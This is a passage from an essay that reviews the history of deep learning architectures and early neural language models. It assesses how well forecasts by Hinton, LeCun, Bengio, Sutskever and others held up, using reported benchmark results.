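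Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, tried it on the MNIST digits. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine with 500 hidden units on the 784 pixels of each image, without using the labels.
2. Freeze its weights, run every image through it, and record the activity of the 500 hidden units.
3. Treat those recordings as a new dataset and train a second machine, also with 500 hidden units, on them.
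4. Do the same for a top layer of 2,000 units, but this time add ten extra inputs that give the digit's label.
5. Adjust all the layers together.

The last step used a two-way method derived from Hinton's earlier work. Most researchers who later took up pretraining used backpropagation instead, and treated the stack of Boltzmann machines as a way to choose the starting weights.

The first four steps took a few hours per layer and left an error rate of 2.49% on the test digits. Adjusting the layers together brought it down to 1.39%, and further training on all 60,000 images brought it to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week. Hinton and colleagues compared this with other published and privately communicated results:

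| Method | Error on test digits |
|---|---|
| Plain network, backpropagation, older settings | 2.95% |
| Plain network, backpropagation, small starting weights and a better error measure | 1.53% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Deep belief network | 1.25% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network with extra distorted examples | 0.4% |

"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" (2006) claimed that its network classified digits better than the best methods trained only to tell the classes apart. This was true only when the methods were given no information about which pixels were neighbours, and the network then made 15 fewer errors per 10,000 digits than the support vector machine. Convolutional networks, which use that information, did better than both with ordinary backpropagation.

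The 1.53% result is the most interesting one in hindsight. Better settings had nearly halved the error of a plain backpropagation network, a far larger gain than the belief network then added. Perhaps tuning backpropagation mattered more than adding Boltzmann machines, but few people drew that conclusion in 2006, when it was much harder to see.

Hinton and colleagues' argument for their method has held up better than the method itself. They pointed out that a network can learn many more parameters without overfitting if it has to model the images themselves, because an image can carry far more information than its label. A label that picks out one of ten digits carries about 3.3 bits, while a black-and-white image of 784 pixels can carry up to 784.

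They also made one of the few early comparisons between the size of an artificial network and the size of a brain. Their network had about 1.7 million weights, roughly as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and they thought that "much bigger networks may be required" to match human recognition of shapes. A year earlier, Hinton (2005) had put the human visual system at trillions of parameters. He didn't say that an artificial network would need that many, but he clearly knew that his own had far fewer.

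### The Hessian-free optimiser and the end of layer-by-layer training

Pretraining soon had a rival from Hinton's own university. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, trained deep networks from random starting weights by taking better steps. Ordinary training uses only the slope of the error. Newton's method, which is centuries old, also uses the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. For a single weight the step is

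−slope / curvature

so the method moves a long way where the curve is nearly straight and a short way where it bends sharply. With N weights, however, the curvature is a table of N² numbers called the Hessian. A network with a million weights would need a trillion of them.

The Hessian-free method never writes the table down. It needs only the product of the Hessian H with a chosen direction d, which can come from two gradients:

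Hd ≈ [∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for all the weights, f is the error and ε is a small number. A standard procedure called conjugate gradients then combines a series of these products into one good step. Martens rarely needed more than 200 such steps, while ordinary training takes tens of thousands of steps that each need less computation.

Martens tested his training method on the networks that Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) had trained using pretraining in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*. Each network compresses its input through a small central layer and then reconstructs the original. Martens got better results without pretraining. He also rejected the usual explanation that deep networks were hard to train because of poor local minima. These did exist, he wrote, but the real problem was long, narrow valleys in the error, where ordinary training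 bounces between the sides and hardly moves along the floor.

Hinton, in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, the undated abstract of a talk, called the optimiser "excellent" and offered it as an alternative to pretraining. Sutskever used it for his text-generating network of 2011. Within three years of Martens's paper, the same people had shown that they could do nearly as well without it. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, with Hinton among the co-authors, went back to ordinary gradient steps. They chose the random starting weights carefully and added momentum, so that each step keeps part of the previous one:

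v ← μv − ε∇f(θ), then θ ← θ + v

Here v is the step, ε sets its size, and μ, a number just below 1, sets how much of the last step to keep. They used a refined version that evaluates the gradient slightly further ahead. The table gives the squared error on three standard tasks; lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary steps, no momentum | Best with momentum | Martens's 2010 result | Improved Hessian-free |
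|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.48 | 0.074 | 0.11 | 0.058 |
| Digits | 2.1 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Faces | 36.4 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 7.5 |

The comparison with Martens's 2010 figures isn't quite fair, because he had also penalised large weights. But momentum, a much simpler method, came close to the improved Hessian-free method on the digits and faces. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because the initial weights were badly chosen.

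Pretraining gave backpropagation a good starting point and protected against overfitting when labelled examples were scarce. Better random initial weights, with help from the rectified linear unit, replaced it as a starting point. Older networks mostly used a smooth S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter, so ten layers of it can shrink the training signal by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, before counting the effect of the weights. A rectified linear unit has a slope of exactly 1 when active. Bengio's group showed in 2011 that deep networks made of these units train much faster, so he too helped to make pretraining unnecessary.

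ImageNet's more than one million labelled photographs largely removed the need for pretraining to prevent overfitting. AlexNet's designers also enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. GPUs made it practical to train the whole network at once. After that, pretraining mostly just added training time. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in their *Nature* review that it had turned out to be "only needed for small data sets".

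The 2006 work still revived interest in deep networks, and speech recognisers that grew out of it went into Android phones in 2012. In his Nobel slides, Hinton compared stacked Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, which helps a reaction along and is not needed afterwards. The comparison describes the history fairly, but in 2006 he and his co-authors presented the method as a better way to learn and did not suggest that it would be temporary.

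Sutskever took a different lesson from the optimiser. In the interview with Beyer, he said his confidence in large networks and plenty of data came from his work on it. He kept that confidence after he gave up the optimiser.

### LeCun's convolutional networks and energy-based models

Convolutional networks were the pioneers' best architectural bet. LeCun had been training them with backpropagation since 1989, and they needed neither pretraining nor a special optimiser. Their main advantage is that they reuse the same weights across the image. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits in 576 positions on an image of 28 by 28, but it needs only 25 weights because it applies the same ones at every position. Connecting every pixel to each of 576 separate units would take 451,584 weights. Sharing weights makes sense if a pattern worth detecting in one corner is also worth detecting in another, which is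 nearly always true of photographs.

In 2015, LeCun and colleagues described convolutional networks as the dominant approach to almost all recognition and detection tasks. Since about 2020, convolutional networks have shared that position with Transformers adapted to images. Still, when most of the field adopted LeCun's design, more than two decades after he proposed it, it worked in much its original form.

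LeCun also favoured energy-based models, a broader family that includes the Boltzmann machine. These models assign an energy E(x, y) to each pair of an input x and a possible answer y, and the energy is low when the two fit together. To make a prediction, the program searches for the y with the lowest energy. Training lowers the energy of correct pairs and raises the energy of others. The approach is attractive because energies, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to one, so there is no need to sum over every possible answer.

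LeCun's group published a method of this kind for learning features in 2006, and he was still recommending the approach in 2020. According to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020), he argued that a network can give a probability to every word in a dictionary but not to every possible frame of a video. When asked to predict the next frame, it produces a blurry average of the possible outcomes. If a ball could roll left or right, for example, the average shows a faint ball on each side. LeCun therefore favored energy-based models with hidden variables, which can represent several possible futures.

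LeCun's argument gives little reason to switch for language, since he says himself that probabilities over words work well there, and the leading language models use them. Many image generators use diffusion, which removes noise from a picture step by step and is mathematically close to gradually lowering an energy function. LeCun gets some credit for that, but his larger claim about learning from video remains unsettled.

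### Pooling and capsules

Convolutional networks usually contain pooling layers. A typical one divides a grid of filter outputs into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. If a block contains 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the next layer receives 0.9 but not its position in the block. This makes the network tolerant of small shifts and reduces computation.

Hinton thought pooling threw away information that vision needs. In a public question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2014, he called it "a big mistake" and added that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster", as recorded in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*. A second KDnuggets account of the session, *Geoff Hinton AMA*, connects the remark to the loss of information about position. Two years earlier, his students had won the ImageNet contest with a network that used pooling layers.

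His proposed replacement, which he had introduced in 2011, was the capsule, a small group of neurons that represents a part of an object together with its position and orientation. Hinton, in *How to force unsupervised neural networks to discover the right representation*, the abstract of another talk, gave the reasoning. A nose keeps the same place relative to its face however the face is turned, so a network that stored this relationship would recognise the face from any angle. In the 2017 version, summarised in *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017), the steps are roughly these:

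1. Each lower capsule outputs a list of numbers describing its part.
2. The network multiplies the list by a learned matrix to predict the description of each larger object that the part might belong to.
3. It compares each prediction with the actual output of the capsule for that object.
4. Where they agree, it sends more of the part's output to that object and less to the others.

Hinton expected this "routing-by-agreement" to be much better than pooling, which he called primitive in a talk abstract from York University. In *Google's AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks*, a profile that HITB reposted, he said "the way we're doing" computer vision "is just wrong", but granted that nothing else worked as well. At the 2020 session that AIhub covered, he told the audience to forget the earlier capsules because "they were all wrong, but this one's right". His proof of concept was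 still on MNIST, and the new version used a kind of Transformer to work out which objects the parts belonged to.

Hinton's view that pooling was a mistake is a judgement about a design, so later events cannot strictly refute it. He identified a real weakness, and he was partly right that better designs would rely on pooling less. Most residual networks shrink the image mainly by moving their filters two pixels at a time, and image Transformers cut it into patches at the start. But capsules, the remedy he backed, did not replace pooling, and twelve years after his remark they are still a minor research topic.

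### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The training signal could also vanish in recurrent networks. Training multiplies the signal by some factor at each step back through a sequence. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 reduces the signal to about 0.00003 of its original strength, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, and Bengio and two colleagues did so in 1994.

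Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a solution in 1997, the long short-term memory (LSTM). It adds a memory cell whose content carries over from one step to the next. In the form that became standard, the update is

c_new = f · c_old + i · g

where g is new information, i controls how much of it enters, and f controls how much of the old content stays. The network learns to set i and f, both between 0 and 1, at each step. With f close to 1, the content and the training signal both pass through almost unchanged. (The 1997 version kept f fixed at 1, and Schmidhuber's group made it adjustable a few years later.) Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that their network could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

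They were right about the problem and had a good solution. By 2014 LSTMs were producing some of the best results in speech recognition and machine translation, including in Sutskever's system, whose design he described in 2024 as what people used before Transformers. But LSTMs are recurrent networks, which have to process words in order, so a computer can't work on the 500th word until it has finished the 499th. That wastes much of the power of a GPU, which is good at doing many things at once. Translation systems also had to pack a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it.

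In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio removed the second limitation with attention. As Sutskever explained the idea to Beyer in 2015, the network issues a query, compares it with every word of the input, and takes an average of the words that gives more weight to the closest matches. In the notation of the Transformer, with a query q and with a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each word,

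aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), and the output is Σ aᵢvᵢ

apart from a scaling factor. Every operation is smooth, so backpropagation can teach the network where to look. Bengio and his colleagues added attention to a recurrent network. Three years later the Transformer's designers kept the attention and dropped the recurrence.

The other missing piece was the residual connection, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced for images in December 2015. An ordinary layer turns its input x into F(x). A residual layer outputs x + F(x), so it only has to learn a correction to x, and the training signal can pass directly back through the addition. He's team used residual connections to train networks of up to 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet contest. The LSTM's memory cell does much the same thing across time steps, and in May 2015 Schmidhuber's group had published a version for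 deep feedforward networks, with adjustable gates.

A Transformer combines these parts. Each block has an attention layer and an ordinary feedforward layer with a simple activation function, each with a residual connection around it, and backpropagation trains the entire stack at once. None of the seven pioneers designed it, although several of its components came from them or their students. In 2014, Bengio could have named attention as an ingredient of the best language model of 2020, and Schmidhuber could have explained why the training signal needs an easy path, but none of the seven described the combination.

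### The forecasts of the 2015 review

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton ended their May 2015 *Nature* review with several forecasts. These don't count towards the pioneers' score, which covers only predictions made before 2015, but they are the clearest joint statement of what the three expected around that time.

They expected systems that use recurrent networks to understand sentences or whole documents to improve greatly once they learned to attend selectively to one part at a time. Attention became even more important than they suggested, though they were wrong to expect such systems to keep relying on recurrent networks. The prediction required knowledge of the field, but it was less daring than it looks now because it partly described work already under way. One of the two papers they cited for it was Bengio's own, from 2014.

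Sutskever was similarly enthusiastic that August, telling Beyer that any really smart system would surely have attention. But he thought the method needed too much computation to be practical for a document of 10,000 words. If every word attends to every other, a text of 100 words needs 10,000 comparisons and one of 10,000 words needs 100 million. Current models handle much longer documents, thanks to faster chips and more efficient methods, and some designers have brought back recurrent layers to reduce computation.

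For vision, the review predicted that much of the progress would come from combining convolutional networks with recurrent ones that used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to decide where to look. This mostly didn't happen. The best systems take in the whole image at once, and improved through residual connections, more data and eventually Transformers. The three had reasoned from the human eye, which has to keep moving because it sees sharply only at its centre, but a computer doesn't have that limitation.

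The last of these forecasts is the hardest to judge. The review acknowledged that supervised learning had overshadowed unsupervised learning but added, "we expect unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term". It argued that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world rather than by being told the name of every object.

### Does pretraining on text vindicate unsupervised learning?

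Language models now get most of their knowledge from unlabelled text, and their makers then adjust them with a much smaller amount of human guidance. On its face, this is the 2006 programme of learning the structure of the data first and using the scarce labels at the end. The term "pretraining" is still used too, including in the name GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". Sutskever co-authored the first GPT paper in 2018.

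Hinton and colleagues had argued that models of the data could support far more parameters than classifiers could, essentially because data supply more information than labels do. This argument also applies to language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words can receive up to about 16 bits from each word it predicts, and a page has hundreds of words. A human label for the whole page, such as "sports" or "politics", might supply two or three bits.

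In August 2015 Sutskever told Beyer that unsupervised learning would count as a success when it let a later supervised system reach an accuracy that was impossible otherwise. He did not know how anyone would achieve this, and he knew of no important application where unsupervised learning made a profound difference. Pretrained language models began to meet this standard in 2018, when they beat systems trained from scratch on a wide range of language tasks.

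However, there is a good case that next-word prediction, the method that won, is closer to the method Hinton was trying to replace than to the one he proposed. It is mathematically ordinary supervised learning in which the text supplies the labels, and backpropagation trains all the layers at once, without Boltzmann machines or a layer-by-layer stage.

The pioneers also did not single out next-word prediction as the way forward for unsupervised learning, although Bengio had built a neural language model in 2000. The 2015 review discusses such models at length, but in a separate section about how networks represent words. Where it mentions unsupervised learning's role in reviving the field, it cites eight papers on subjects such as deep Boltzmann machines and sparse coding, none of them about predicting the next word. The closest is a 2008 paper by Bengio's group on networks that restore damaged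 inputs. Google's BERT, a 2018 language model, learned in a similar way, by filling in missing words.

Another objection is that "unsupervised learning" is so broad that almost any success without human labels would have counted as a win for the bet. It would have looked just as good if the breakthrough had come from video, robots or brain-like machines with no backpropagation.

It is fairest to credit Hinton, LeCun and Bengio for the principle of learning from unlabelled data, but not for the method they proposed. The principle was a substantive claim, because a critic in 2013 could reasonably have said, as many people believed, that labelled data had proved more useful and the rest was a distraction. Sutskever's remarks show that even a pioneer couldn't point to a counterexample two years later. The three held on to the idea throughout that period, with sound reason. But someone who followed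 their technical advice from 2006 would have spent the next decade improving Boltzmann machines. LeCun later preferred the term "self-supervised" for learning in which the training targets come from the data itself. That term fits language models much better than "unsupervised", and it came into wide use only after the method had started to work.

| Design | Main backers | Date | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
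|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine | Hinton, Sejnowski | 1983–85 | Learns hidden causes from local information, as the brain does | Too slow in its original form |
| Convolutional network | LeCun | From 1989 | Learned features beat hand-designed ones | Won in 2012; now shares vision with Transformers |
| LSTM | Hochreiter, Schmidhuber | 1997 | Connects events more than 1,000 steps apart | A leading design for speech and translation until the Transformer |
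| Deep belief network | Hinton | 2006 | Makes deep networks trainable and beats rival general methods on digits | Helped revive the field; dropped for most supervised tasks after about 2012 |
| Energy-based models | LeCun | From 2006 | Can represent many possible answers without probabilities | Not used in leading language models; related to image generators; open for video |
| Hessian-free optimiser | Martens, Sutskever, Hinton | 2010 | Trains deep networks without pretraining | Nearly matched by simple momentum in 2013 |
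| Capsules | Hinton | From 2011 | Better than pooling, which he called "a big mistake" in 2014 | Have not replaced standard designs |
| Attention | Bengio and colleagues | 2014 | Improves translation by recurrent networks | Central to the Transformer, without the recurrence |
| Unsupervised learning in general | Hinton, LeCun, Bengio | 2006; forecast in 2015 | Will become far more important than it was | Right for language models, through a different method |

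## What they expected machines to do with language

The best-known neural networks today are chatbots, so the pioneers' reputation depends heavily on what they expected networks to do with language. Hinton trained a network on simple statements about families in the mid-1980s, Bengio's group built a neural language model around 2000, and Sutskever had a network writing paragraphs of English in 2011. All three are technical ancestors of ChatGPT, but their builders had much narrower aims.

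### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, invented two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, whose trees had exactly the same shape. He wrote each fact about them as a person, a relationship and a second person. One such fact is that Colin has an aunt, Jennifer. The network received the first two items and had to supply the third:

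1. The input layer had 24 units for the people and 12 for the relationships. One unit in each group was on.
2. Each group fed six units of its own, which had to describe the person or the relationship as a pattern of activity.
3. Both sets of six fed a layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person.

That makes 576 connections. The two trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, going through the list 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. It is very unlikely to have done this by luck, since each correct answer required all 24 outputs to be on the correct side of 0.5, but eight answers is a very small test.

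Hinton was more interested in what the six units for people had learned. One separated the English from the Italians, another recorded a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family, though nobody had given the network these categories. Most of the units did not distinguish nationality, so what the network learned about one family tended to carry over to the other.

He wanted to show that a network could choose such patterns for itself, since in earlier demonstrations the experimenter had picked them. This was a question about how brains might represent concepts, and he presented the work to the Cognitive Science Society. According to Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications*, a book on psychology and neurobiology later reprinted it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used the same experiment in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*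 and described the task as storing the information in two family trees. None of this presents the network as a step towards machines that can use language in general.

Two of Hinton's footnotes bear on language. In one he remarked that words work much like his input units, because a word's form indicates almost nothing about its meaning. He added that getting from words to meanings must be far more complex than his simulation, since a word like "bank" is ambiguous and the intended sense is clear only from the whole phrase. Modern language models use context in roughly this way, adjusting their representation of each word based on the words around it. Hinton identified the problem correctly but didn't propose a solution.

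In the other footnote he explained why the network only filled in the third item. He would have preferred one that could complete a fact from any two items, but it would have been bigger and slower to train. This shortcut, predicting what comes next from what came before, now makes the network look like a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Hinton now calls his 1986 network a "little language model". He told a conference in Las Vegas that it had about 1,000 weights, a generously rounded figure, and that modern models work in broadly the same way (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). But he also said that it "wasn't introduced as a technology for doing language" and that he had meant it as a theory of how people learn what words mean. His account is fair, and it means the network was not a prediction about what machines would do with language. Gundersen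 (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, also starts from the idea of distributed representations and cites both 1986 papers. That is a reasonable history of the idea, but it does not show that the inventors predicted what their work would lead to.

### Bengio's neural language model

In the 1990s a language model was essentially a table of counts. A trigram model, for instance, estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the same two words in the training text. Counting quickly stops working as the context gets longer. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, so almost any long sequence is new to the model.

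Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, the journal version of the work Bengio had begun publishing in 2000, used distributed representations to get round this. A model that has read about a cat walking in a bedroom, they argued, should also find it plausible that a dog was running in a room, because the words play similar roles. Their model worked like this:

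1. Give every word in the vocabulary its own list of 30 to 100 numbers, random at first.
2. Join together the lists for the last few words (between two and five of them).
3. Feed the result through a hidden layer and calculate a score yᵢ for every word i that could come next.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities: P(i) = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ).
5. Use backpropagation to adjust both the network and the lists, so that the word that really came next becomes more probable.

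Today's language models still follow this outline, with a Transformer in the middle and a far longer context.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, the geometric average of 1/P, where P is the probability the model gave to each word that actually occurred. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words of varied English, they reached 252. The best table of counts reached 312, which is 24% higher, and they reported the difference as 24%. But they got 252 by averaging the network's predictions with those of a trigram model. Without that averaging, the network they would have chosen scored 276, which reduces the difference to 13%.

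On a larger set of Associated Press news, with 14 million words of training text, the combined model scored 109 against 117, a gap of about 8%. This advantage was narrower than on the smaller dataset, but the network would probably have improved with more training, since it showed no sign of overfitting after only five passes through the text. The network had almost 12 million parameters by their formula, and those five passes took three weeks on 40 processors.

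Bengio and colleagues hoped for better speech recognition, translation and information retrieval. They rightly suggested developing faster training methods, so that models could learn from hundreds of millions of words or more, and extending the context to a whole paragraph. They also suggested building in knowledge from grammars and from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but the field moved away from this. In a 2018 lecture that Wright quotes, Hinton said that it works much better to start with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever".

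They did not report having the model write anything or suggest that it might hold a conversation. For the next decade, other people mostly used it as a component in their own systems. According to *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which Bengio co-wrote, translation systems had often used such networks to rescore their output. A conventional program proposed a list of translations, and the network helped to pick the best one.

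Bengio and his co-authors also credited Schmidhuber with an earlier proposal, from 1996, to compress text using a network that predicts the next character. Good prediction makes for good compression because a character to which the network assigns a high probability can be stored in very few bits. Sutskever's 2011 work belongs to this line of research.

### The network that wrote text in 2011

Neural networks were still marginal in language processing in 2011. The most spectacular language system that year was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to Physics Today, its programmers had given it explicit rules for processing language. *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) described a network that learned English from raw text, one character at a time.

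The network summarizes the text so far in 1,500 numbers. After each character, it updates these numbers and gives a probability for each of the 86 characters that could come next. To generate text, it picks one at random according to those probabilities, uses it as the next input, and repeats the process.

An ordinary recurrent network combines the old summary and the new character by adding their effects. Sutskever and his co-authors thought this too weak for text. If the network has just read "fix" or "break" and the next letter is "i", then "n" is very likely to follow, because the word is probably "fixing" or "breaking". The verb or the "i" alone is much weaker evidence. They therefore gave each character its own set of connections for updating the summary. Storing all 86 sets in full would have taken about 194 million weights (86 × 1,500 × 1,500), so they built the sets from shared parts,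 which brought the whole network down to 4.9 million.

Training took eight high-end GPUs about five days for each dataset, using the Hessian-free optimiser. They reported the results in bits per character,

b = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(the character that came next)

where N is the number of characters in the test. A model that gives all 86 characters equal odds needs 6.4 bits, and lower is better. Each dataset had about 100 million characters, and for the last column they trained the network on the much larger collections from which two of the datasets came.

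| Text | Sequence memoizer | PAQ | Neural network | Neural network, over 1 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| *New York Times* | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Machine learning papers | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.31 | – |

The sequence memoizer is a statistical method that looks for exact matches with passages it has already processed. PAQ is a compression program that blends many hand-picked models, some of which work with whole words. The network beat the sequence memoizer, previously the best single method, though only very slightly on the newspaper text, and it did clearly worse than PAQ on all three texts.

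The network trained on Wikipedia continued the opening "The meaning of life is" with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". Two sentences later it wrote, "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests". This sample was the most intriguing of fewer than ten attempts. The network could spell, and much of its text was grammatical for a few words at a time, but it made no sense. When given a list that began with England, Spain, France and Germany, the network once added Massachusetts and once added "cars, and direct schools".

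Some of the network's other abilities were more promising. The researchers gave it the beginning of a citation to an invented author, "ABC et al", with and without an opening bracket. When the bracket was there, the network added a year and closed the bracket; otherwise it put the year in brackets. The string with the bracket never occurred in its training text, so a program that relied on exact matches could not have done this. In another test, the researchers scrambled seven words in each of 500 passages from *Anna Karenina*. Out of 5,040 possible orders, the network rated the correct one highest 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the memoizer.

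They used the phrase "to our surprise" when describing how much high-level structure the generated text had. This is quite strong evidence that the people who knew most about the method had not expected it to produce even this much.

"Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks" (2011) gave mostly practical reasons for the work, such as better file compression and easier typing for people with physical disabilities. It also gave a more ambitious reason, which it labelled speculative. A program can predict some text from spelling, grammar and simple associations ("milk" often follows "cow"), but beyond some point further improvement "must result from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning". The paper cited Marcus Hutter for the idea that perfect compression would require something equivalent to intelligence. Hutter had supervised Legg's doctorate and launched a prize for compressing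 Wikipedia in 2006. This is still one of the best arguments for why predicting text should produce useful abilities, and two of the seven pioneers endorsed a version of it in print eleven years before ChatGPT.

### The "brute force" forecast

At the end of the 2011 paper, Sutskever and colleagues wrote that "it is possible that brute force alone would be sufficient" to reach an even higher standard of performance if a network with "millions of units and billions of connections" could be trained. They added that this would take considerably more computing power.

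They were right. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion connections and wrote far better English than anything from 2011, although it used a different design. The remark also includes a rough number, billions of connections, which meant a network at least several hundred times larger than theirs. The pioneers' statements about scale before 2012 almost never include a number.

The statement is still a weak forecast, though it deserves credit as a conjecture in the right direction. "It is possible" rules nothing out, so the statement would have survived even if billions of connections had achieved very little, and it gives no date. For a network that wrote about street forests, a higher standard of performance could mean merely fewer bits per character and fewer obvious mistakes in the text. They didn't say that a larger network would answer questions or follow instructions.

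Their own evidence for brute force was mixed. Training on much larger collections of text improved the network only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits on Wikipedia and from 1.48 to 1.47 on the *New York Times*. They sensibly concluded that 100 million characters were nearly enough for a network of that size. After training on the larger Wikipedia set, it did almost as well on new text (1.55) as on its training text (1.54), so it was hardly overfitting, and a bigger network was the obvious thing to try next. But their most direct test of brute force had been discouraging. They had enlarged an ordinary recurrent network, found that the gain per connection was too small for it to compete, and changed the design for that reason.

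They also misjudged the alternatives. They wrote that an ordinary recurrent network, trained with their optimiser, outperformed the LSTM even on tasks that need a long memory. Three years later Sutskever built his translation system out of LSTMs, but he had begun to change his mind well before that. In the introduction to his thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, 2013), he wrote that the last set of experiments contradicted "many of the beliefs that motivated the research" in the earlier chapters, because simple momentum could do much of what he had thought required the special optimiser. He presented the text generator as one application of that optimiser, followed by a network that controls a simulated limb. He was plainly excited by the results, but he didn't treat predicting text as a route to general intelligence.

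Hinton made a firmer prediction in his online course in 2012. He told students that recurrent language models improved more with extra data than other methods did, and that it would therefore be very hard for those methods to catch up as datasets and computers grew. The prediction was specific enough to test, and it came true for neural networks as a whole, though not for recurrent ones. He was cautious about how much the existing networks understood, and warned students not to read too much into the text one of them had generated about the meaning of life.

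### Conversation as a prediction problem

In a talk at Google in April 2012, Tomáš Mikolov of Brno University of Technology drew the clearest early link between predicting words and holding a conversation. He was not one of the seven pioneers, but he was building the strongest recurrent language models at the time. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, observed that the test "can be in principle seen as a language modeling problem". Given the conversation so far, a good language model should assign a high probability to a correct reply. One of his examples was the probability of "red" after "The color of roses is".

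A chatbot works this way, treating the conversation as a text and predicting how it continues. Mikolov also had better evidence about scale than the Toronto group. He found that a recurrent network's improvement over the best table of counts for the *Wall Street Journal*, measured in bits per word, rose from 3.7% with 223,000 words of training text to 8.7% with 36 million. When he added data but kept the network small, the advantage shrank, so the network had to grow with the text. On a speech recognition task, enlarging the hidden layer from 40 units to 640 cut the error rate from 13.4% to 12.1%.

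Even so, Mikolov did not predict that a network would pass the test. Near the end of the talk he asked, "But are we any closer to 'intelligent language models'?" In his closing slides, he wrote that recurrent networks produced much more meaningful text than tables of counts did, but that many simple patterns in language were still beyond them. He correctly described what a conversational machine could be, but did not claim that anyone would build one this way. He thanked Bengio and Sutskever for their help with the work, so at least two of the pioneers were close enough to know his thinking.

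### Translation in 2014

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) moved from continuing a text to transforming one text into another. It used two LSTMs to translate English into French. The first converted an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. The second was in effect a language model conditioned on that list, and it generated the French sentence.

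BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matches human translations. The new system scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. When the network instead chose from 1,000 candidates that the conventional system had produced for each sentence, the score rose to 36.5, which the three described as close to the previous best. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) says that the network by itself matched the best non-neural systems. That is slightly generous, since even 36.5 fell short of the record. The result was impressive mainly because the network had almost no built-in knowledge of either language, while its competitors had taken years to engineer.

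The three presented it as a general method for converting one sequence into another with few assumptions about either. This generality was the most forward-looking thing about the paper and fits the confidence in large networks that Sutskever expressed when he presented it. A question and its answer are also a pair of sequences, as are a remark and a reply. In 2015 Vinyals and Le trained a similar network on film subtitles and help-desk chats, and it could keep up a simple conversation. The only application in the 2014 abstract, however, is translation. Google Translate switched to a neural network only two years later, in 2016, according to Knott's *How do 'Large Language Models' work?*

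The method still had to be trained separately for each task on a large collection of paired examples. GPT-2 and its successors learned some translation as a side effect of training on web text. Moving from the first kind of system to the second required another idea, which the 2014 result did not directly suggest.

### Hinton on video, text and "thought vectors"

In his 2014 Reddit session, Hinton named videos and text as the most exciting areas for the next five years. He said he would be disappointed if by then nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened", as KDnuggets recorded. Unlike most of the pioneers' remarks about language, this one has a deadline of late 2019.

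By then several research groups had systems that could write a sentence about a short clip, or a string of sentences about the events in a longer one. VideoBERT, which Google researchers published in 2019, could caption cooking videos. The captions were often generic, repetitive or wrong, and no system could give a connected account of an arbitrary YouTube video. Models that did this reasonably well appeared in about 2023 and 2024. Systems had done better with text. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and other language models had matched human scores on some reading tests, though people disagreed fiercely about whether they were "really understanding" text, in Hinton's phrase.

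Read leniently, the forecast could be called a success because of the captioning systems of 2019, but on a strict reading it came true four or five years late. I would choose the strict reading, because a list of captions is not a story. Since careful readers could disagree, Hinton gets credit under the scoring rule for the direction, and the date counts neither for nor against him. He also gave no probability, and "I will be disappointed" expresses something between a hope and an expectation.

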